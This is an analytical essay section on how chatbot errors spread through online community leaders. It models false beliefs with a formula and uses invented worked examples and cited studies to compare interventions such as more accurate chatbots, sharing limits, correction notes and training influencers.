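A rule helps only if moderators can enforce it. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators who together ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews don't represent moderators in general.

The moderators looked for signs of AI in a post's wording or a user's behaviour, a method they knew was slow and unreliable. Some also used detection software, but none of it worked well enough to rely on alone. They were careful about accusing anyone, and research cited by Lloyd and colleagues supports that caution, finding that detectors did no better than chance or were biased against non-native English speakers. Spotting AI text by its style has probably become harder since the interviews in summer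 2023.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether a post is accurate. The shrimp moderator wrote her recommendation in her own words, so it had no signs of AI use. A member who used AI to translate an accurate warning about copper could have it removed. Strict bans may also do other harm. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in which a ban on generative AI reduced the number and quality of questions and answers.

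A forum could instead make rules about risky claims, whether a person or an AI wrote them. For example, it could require anyone who recommends a medicine to post a photo of the ingredients. That would have exposed the copper if the rule had also applied to the moderator. I know of no reason such a rule would need AI detection, but nobody seems to have tested one against model errors.

### Unpaid work and unrequested chatbots

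Reddit's moderators are volunteers, and those in the interviews said AI content added to an already heavy workload. Some felt that clear rules had made it no worse than other unwanted posts. But checking facts would take longer than removing obvious spam. If a forum gets 40 posts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take nearly seven hours of unpaid work. If only four of those posts recommend a medicine or a dose, checking just those would take 40 minutes, which a small team could share.

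Platforms can add to moderators' work without asking them, as Meta did when it put a chatbot in the mushroom group. Lloyd and colleagues recommend that platforms let communities opt out of generative AI features, but a volunteer would still have to notice the new feature and find the setting. If a moderator checks the group only on Sundays and the platform adds a chatbot on a Monday, beginners could ask it about mushrooms for six days before she can turn it off. Requiring the platform to get her permission first would prevent this.

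## Comparing the points of intervention

More accurate chatbots, trained influencers, correction notes and sharing limits act at different points between the model and the followers, and no study has tested them all on the same claims. A simple formula shows what such a comparison would depend on:

false beliefs = leaders × claims each leader posts × share drafted with AI × error rate × share of errors not caught × audience × 1/(1 − R) × share who believe

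The first five factors give the number of errors leaders post. The audience and the resharing number, R, turn those errors into exposures, and the last factor turns exposures into beliefs.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Factor | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 10 | 10 leaders |
| Claims each leader posts in a year | 100 | 1,000 claims |
| Share drafted with AI | 40% | 400 AI-drafted claims |
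| Error rate | 10% | 40 errors |
| Share of errors not caught | 75% | 30 errors posted |
| Audience of each leader | 8,000 | 240,000 direct exposures |
| 1/(1 − R), with R = 0.2 | 1.25 | 300,000 exposures |
| Share who believe | 20% | 60,000 false beliefs |

The total counts a person once for each error they believe, so a follower who believes three errors counts three times. The next table changes one input at a time.

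| Change | Exposures | False beliefs | Reduction in false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 60,000 | |
| Chatbots make half as many errors | 150,000 | 30,000 | 50% |
| A limit on sharing halves R | 266,667 | 53,333 | 11% |
| A label lowers belief by 10% on the 30% of posts it reaches | 300,000 | 58,200 | 3% |

Halving the audience, the share of errors that go uncaught or the share of people who believe them would also cut false beliefs by 50%. Every factor except R works this way, so acting early has no automatic advantage over acting late. A measure's value depends on how large a cut it can achieve, how many posts it reaches and how much it costs. The label does badly because it has a small effect and is missing from most posts.

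R differs from the other factors because limits on sharing do more where resharing is already heavy. Halving an R of 0.8 would have cut false beliefs by 67%. In general, reducing R by a share s prevents more false beliefs than the same percentage cut to another factor only if R is greater than 1/(2 − s). This threshold is two-thirds for a 50% cut and about one-half for a very small cut.

When an intervention raises the share of errors that leaders catch, the percentage increase in that share can mislead readers about how much the number of posted errors falls. If training doubles the share from 25% to 50%, the number of errors posted falls by a third, from 30 to 20. Doubling it from 5% to 10% would reduce posted errors by only about 5%.

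### Replacing invented inputs with measured ones

The 40% for AI drafting is close to the 44% of professional creators who said they used AI for ideas or scripts, although the 44% is a share of creators, not claims. The 10% error rate lies between the results for two leading models on Artificial Analysis's difficult questions, where Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 5% wrong answers and Claude Fable 5.1 about 22%. A leader who switched from Claude Fable 5.1 to Gemini 4 Carbon would avoid about three-quarters of the wrong answers but would also get fewer right ones. Nobody has measured what share of chatbot errors leaders catch.

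Data from X give a rough value for R. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates that posts with notes would have averaged 2,234 reposts without the notes. No more than about 1,571 of these would have come directly from the original post, so at least 30% would have been reposts of reposts. In the formula, R equals the share of reposts that come from earlier reposts, so these figures suggest an R of about 0.3.

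A second calculation gives a similar answer. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected, but only 13.5% fewer views. If R is 0.3 and the note makes each viewer 38% less likely to repost, the formula predicts drops close to these, 47% for reposts and 14% for views. Halving this R would cut exposures by about 18% instead of 11%. However, the posts averaged nearly 3 million views and were often political, so their R may not apply to a shrimp forum.

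The same data help to estimate what correction notes achieve. About 59% of a post's views came before its note, so the note could affect only the remaining 41%. If the note halved belief among the people who saw it, that and the fall in views would together cut false beliefs about the claim by 23%. But only 16.9% of the posts for which someone proposed a note got one, so the average cut across all these posts would be about 4%. Even if the notes convinced every later viewer, the average would rise only to 7%. Putting notes on more posts, and sooner, would therefore help more than making them more persuasive.

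It may be hard to persuade people to change whom they follow. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a field experiment that used advertisements to reach X users who followed prolific spreaders of health misinformation. The advertisements didn't change whom these users followed. A platform can still reduce a leader's audience by ranking her posts lower.

### How the ranking changes

The next table tries unfavourable and favourable inputs for each measure. They are guesses, informed by measured results where there are any.

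| Measure | Unfavourable case | Reduction in false beliefs | Favourable case | Reduction in false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate chatbots | Errors fall by 30% in 40% of drafts | 12% | Errors fall by 70% in all drafts | 70% |
| Halving R | R starts at 0.1 | 5% | R starts at 0.8 | 67% |
| Training leaders | A quarter take part and then catch 35% of errors | 3% | 80% take part and then catch 70% of errors | 48% |
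| Correction notes | 5% of posts get one, which cuts belief by 20% | 1% | 50% of posts get one, which cuts belief by 40% | 20% |
| Provenance labels | Influencers read scripts aloud, so no posts get a label | 0% | 61% of posts get one, which cuts belief by 10% | 6% |

Making chatbots more accurate ranks first in both columns, but the ranges overlap a lot. If chatbots improve only slightly and training works very well, training ranks higher (48% versus 12%). A sharing limit can rank first or close to last, depending almost entirely on R. Provenance labels stay near the bottom, though they could do more against synthetic personas.

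The factors can also affect one another. Suppose chatbots make half as many errors, but the remaining ones are harder to spot, so the share that leaders miss rises from 75% to 90%. The number of errors they post then falls by 40% rather than 50%. A measure that lowers belief may also reduce sharing, but not necessarily by as much, since Choi and colleagues found only a moderate link between the two in real people.

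Cost can change the order again. Suppose training costs $500 a person, and training five of the ten leaders cuts false beliefs by 10%. That prevents 6,000 false beliefs for $2,500, or about 42 cents each. A developer who spends $1 million to halve its chatbot's errors prevents 30,000 in this community, at about $33 each. But if 1,000 similar communities use the chatbot, the cost falls to about 3 cents each. A charity with a small budget might still reasonably choose to train leaders, even though improving the chatbot would prevent more false beliefs overall.

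*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, suggests that system-wide measures such as demoting false content might reduce its spread more than measures aimed at individuals. But it adds that individual measures pose less risk to free expression and depend less on technology companies' willingness to act. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) makes a similar point about restricting real people's accounts, which can also have unintended effects.

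### A simulation of combined measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) provide the best available test of the sharing part of the formula in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They collected 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of interest in false or misleading stories about the 2020 US election. They fitted each burst with a model in which posts from accounts with more followers draw more attention to the story, and attention fades over time. Then they simulated the bursts again with various interventions and counted the posts.

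One intervention was a nudge that made everyone somewhat less likely to spread the stories. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions for an R of 0.77, which fits the data well.

| Reduction in individual sharing | Fewer posts in the simulation | Fewer posts according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 14% |
| 10% | 26% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 56% | 57% |

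The simulation and the formula agree closely, although the simulation is much more complicated. This also supports the idea that sharing limits work well where resharing is heavy. Halving an R of 0.77 would cut posts by about 63%, more than halving any other factor would.

This R is much higher than the 0.3 from the Community Notes data. Election stories may spread more easily. Another likely reason is that Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted every post about a story, including those by people who retold it in their own words, whereas the other figures include only reposts of a single post. A claim can therefore have a higher R than any one post about it. In a hobby forum, a member who has read the moderator's advice is likely to repeat it in a new thread, and restricting the share button would not prevent that.

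In the simulation, removing every post about a story after 30 minutes reduced the total by 94%, and doing so after four hours reduced it by 56%. Both figures assume that the platform catches every story. The effect was far smaller when it acted on only a fifth of them.

Bans on individual accounts had a modest effect. Removing verified accounts after they had taken part in three false stories cut posts by 12.7%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report a 30% cut from removing 1,504 accounts in early 2021, but the range they give for that estimate is 10.2% to 22.7%, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

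They then combined mild versions of the measures. The platform slowed 5% of the stories by 10% after two hours and later removed 20% of those. A nudge reduced sharing by 10%, the accounts banned in 2021 stayed banned, and the three-strikes rule also covered accounts with more than 100,000 followers. Together these measures cut posts by 53.3%, and a stricter version cut them by 63.0%.

Most of the combined effect seems to come from simply multiplying the effects of the individual measures. If one measure leaves 74% of the posts and a second leaves 87% of those, about 64% remain. By this calculation, the nudge, the bans and the three-strikes rule for verified accounts would together cut posts by roughly 46% to 55%, depending on which figure for the bans is right. Similarly, halving chatbot errors, lowering R from 0.2 to 0.1 and training leaders for a 10% cut would together reduce false beliefs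 by 60%, compared with 50% for halving chatbot errors alone.

*Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026), a more recent simulation of six types of network, also supports combining measures. In a network dominated by influencers, a mix of measures reduced the peak share of people affected from 95% to 30%. Activating trusted members worked less consistently. In random networks, it reduced the peak only from 81% to 68%. Everyone recovered eventually, but that would be little help to a keeper who had already put copper in the tank.

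Both simulations start after someone has posted the false claim, so they can't show whether better chatbots or trained leaders would do more than a platform's measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured posts instead of beliefs, and they point out that beliefs often need support from several people before they spread. They also couldn't test their results in an experiment because that would have required Twitter to change its rules for millions of users.

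R depends partly on a platform's policies. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied about a billion posts that US adults reshared around the 2020 election. Most content spread from Pages, which organisations and celebrities use to reach large audiences, but misinformation relied more on long chains of ordinary users. The researchers, some of whom work at Meta, think this was probably because Facebook reduced the reach of Pages and groups that repeatedly posted false claims, but had no equivalent rule for users. If a platform restricts large accounts in this way, more of the remaining misinformation may travel through resharing, which would make sharing limits more useful.

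### Protecting the best-connected people

The worked example gives every leader 8,000 followers, so it doesn't matter which one gets training. If one leader instead had 44,000 followers and the other nine had 4,000 each, the total would still be 80,000, but the choice would matter. If training cuts the errors a leader posts by 20%, training the leader with the most followers would reduce false beliefs by 11%, while training one of the others would reduce them by only 1%.

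In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same pattern by simulating a disease that people can catch repeatedly. When everyone had a similar number of contacts, the disease died out once about 38% of people were immune, and immunising the best-connected people first was no better than choosing at random. When a few people had far more contacts than the rest, immunising the best-connected 16% was enough, but random immunisation failed unless it covered nearly everyone.

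Those figures don't carry over directly to opinion leaders. An immune person never passes on the disease, but a trained influencer may still miss half of the errors. The advantage of immunising well-connected people also depends on their being able to reach all their contacts. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* reports that immunising them helps much less when everyone can reach only the same number of people at a time. The earlier figures therefore fit an influencer who reaches her whole audience with one video better than a moderator who answers members one by one.

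The best people to train aren't always those with the most followers. In *Inverse targeting*, Schneider, Mihaljev and Herrmann (2011) chose people by how much they helped hold the network together. Their method was up to 33% more efficient on real networks than immunising the most connected people. If two aquarium channels have the same viewers, for example, it may be better to train one host and a member who carries news between two forums than to train both hosts.

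In *Network Prebunking Problem*, Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) simulated prebunking, or warning people about misinformation before they see it, on two networks of Twitter users who had shared news stories. They assumed that a warning made each person about half as likely, on average, to fall for a false story. Warning up to 200 people at random did almost nothing. Warning the best-connected users helped a little, but the best method chose people who were both likely to receive a false story and likely to believe it. By the same logic, training should go to leaders who have a large audience, often ask chatbots and rarely check the answers. A large channel with its own fact-checkers would benefit less from training.

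Watts and Dodds note that influential people may be harder to find and recruit than average ones, so whether targeting them is worthwhile depends on how much harder it is. Finding them should be easy in a niche community, because members can usually name the people whose advice they follow. Persuading them to take the training may be harder.

### What the formula leaves out

Suppose three leaders share the same followers and all repeat one chatbot's error. If each post convinces 20% of those who don't yet believe the claim, 49% believe it after all three. Training that stops one leader reduces this to 36%, a cut of about a quarter. Correcting the chatbot stops all three posts. Fixing the source is therefore better than the formula suggests when leaders make the same mistakes.

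Repeated exposure may also increase sharing. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) found that users of the social network Truth Social were more likely to have shared an election rumour the more often they had seen it. This doesn't prove that later exposures are more persuasive than the first. Even if each exposure had the same small effect, people who saw a rumour more often would be more likely to have shared it, because they had more chances to.

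The formula does not account for severity of harm, so it counts a wrong stitch in a crochet pattern the same as a misidentified mushroom. If only one of the 30 posted errors could poison someone, a chatbot that abstained on that question alone would reduce false beliefs by about 3%, but it could prevent nearly all the serious harm. A ranking by harm would favour measures that can target dangerous claims, such as caution about doses or a forum rule about medicines.

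The leaders in the example also post 360 correct AI-drafted claims, which produce 720,000 true beliefs at the same rates. Halving R for every post prevents 6,667 false beliefs but also 80,000 true ones, or 12 for each false one. That would be worthwhile only if a false belief did more than 12 times as much harm as a true belief did good. Correction notes and more accurate chatbots mostly avoid suppressing true claims, provided that they are right.

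Leaders write the other 600 claims themselves. If 20% of those are wrong, they post 120 of their own errors as well as the chatbots' 30. Halving the chatbots' errors then removes 15 out of 150, a cut of 10%, while halving R still achieves a cut of 11%. In nutrition, where popular influencers already post so much misinformation, measures that work on any false claim may therefore do more than better chatbots. Better chatbots would do more if leaders also used them to check their own claims.

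**Followers who ask a chatbot directly.** Suppose the 80,000 followers each ask a chatbot five questions a year about the subject, get wrong answers 10% of the time and believe half of them. That adds 20,000 false beliefs a year that never pass through a leader. Halving the chatbots' error rate would also halve these. Neither training leaders nor changing how platforms handle posts would affect them.

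If a developer cuts its chatbot's error rate from 10% to 5% by making it refuse more questions, some opinion leaders will switch to a less cautious chatbot. If a third of their drafting moves to a rival that is wrong 20% of the time, the average error rate returns to 10%.
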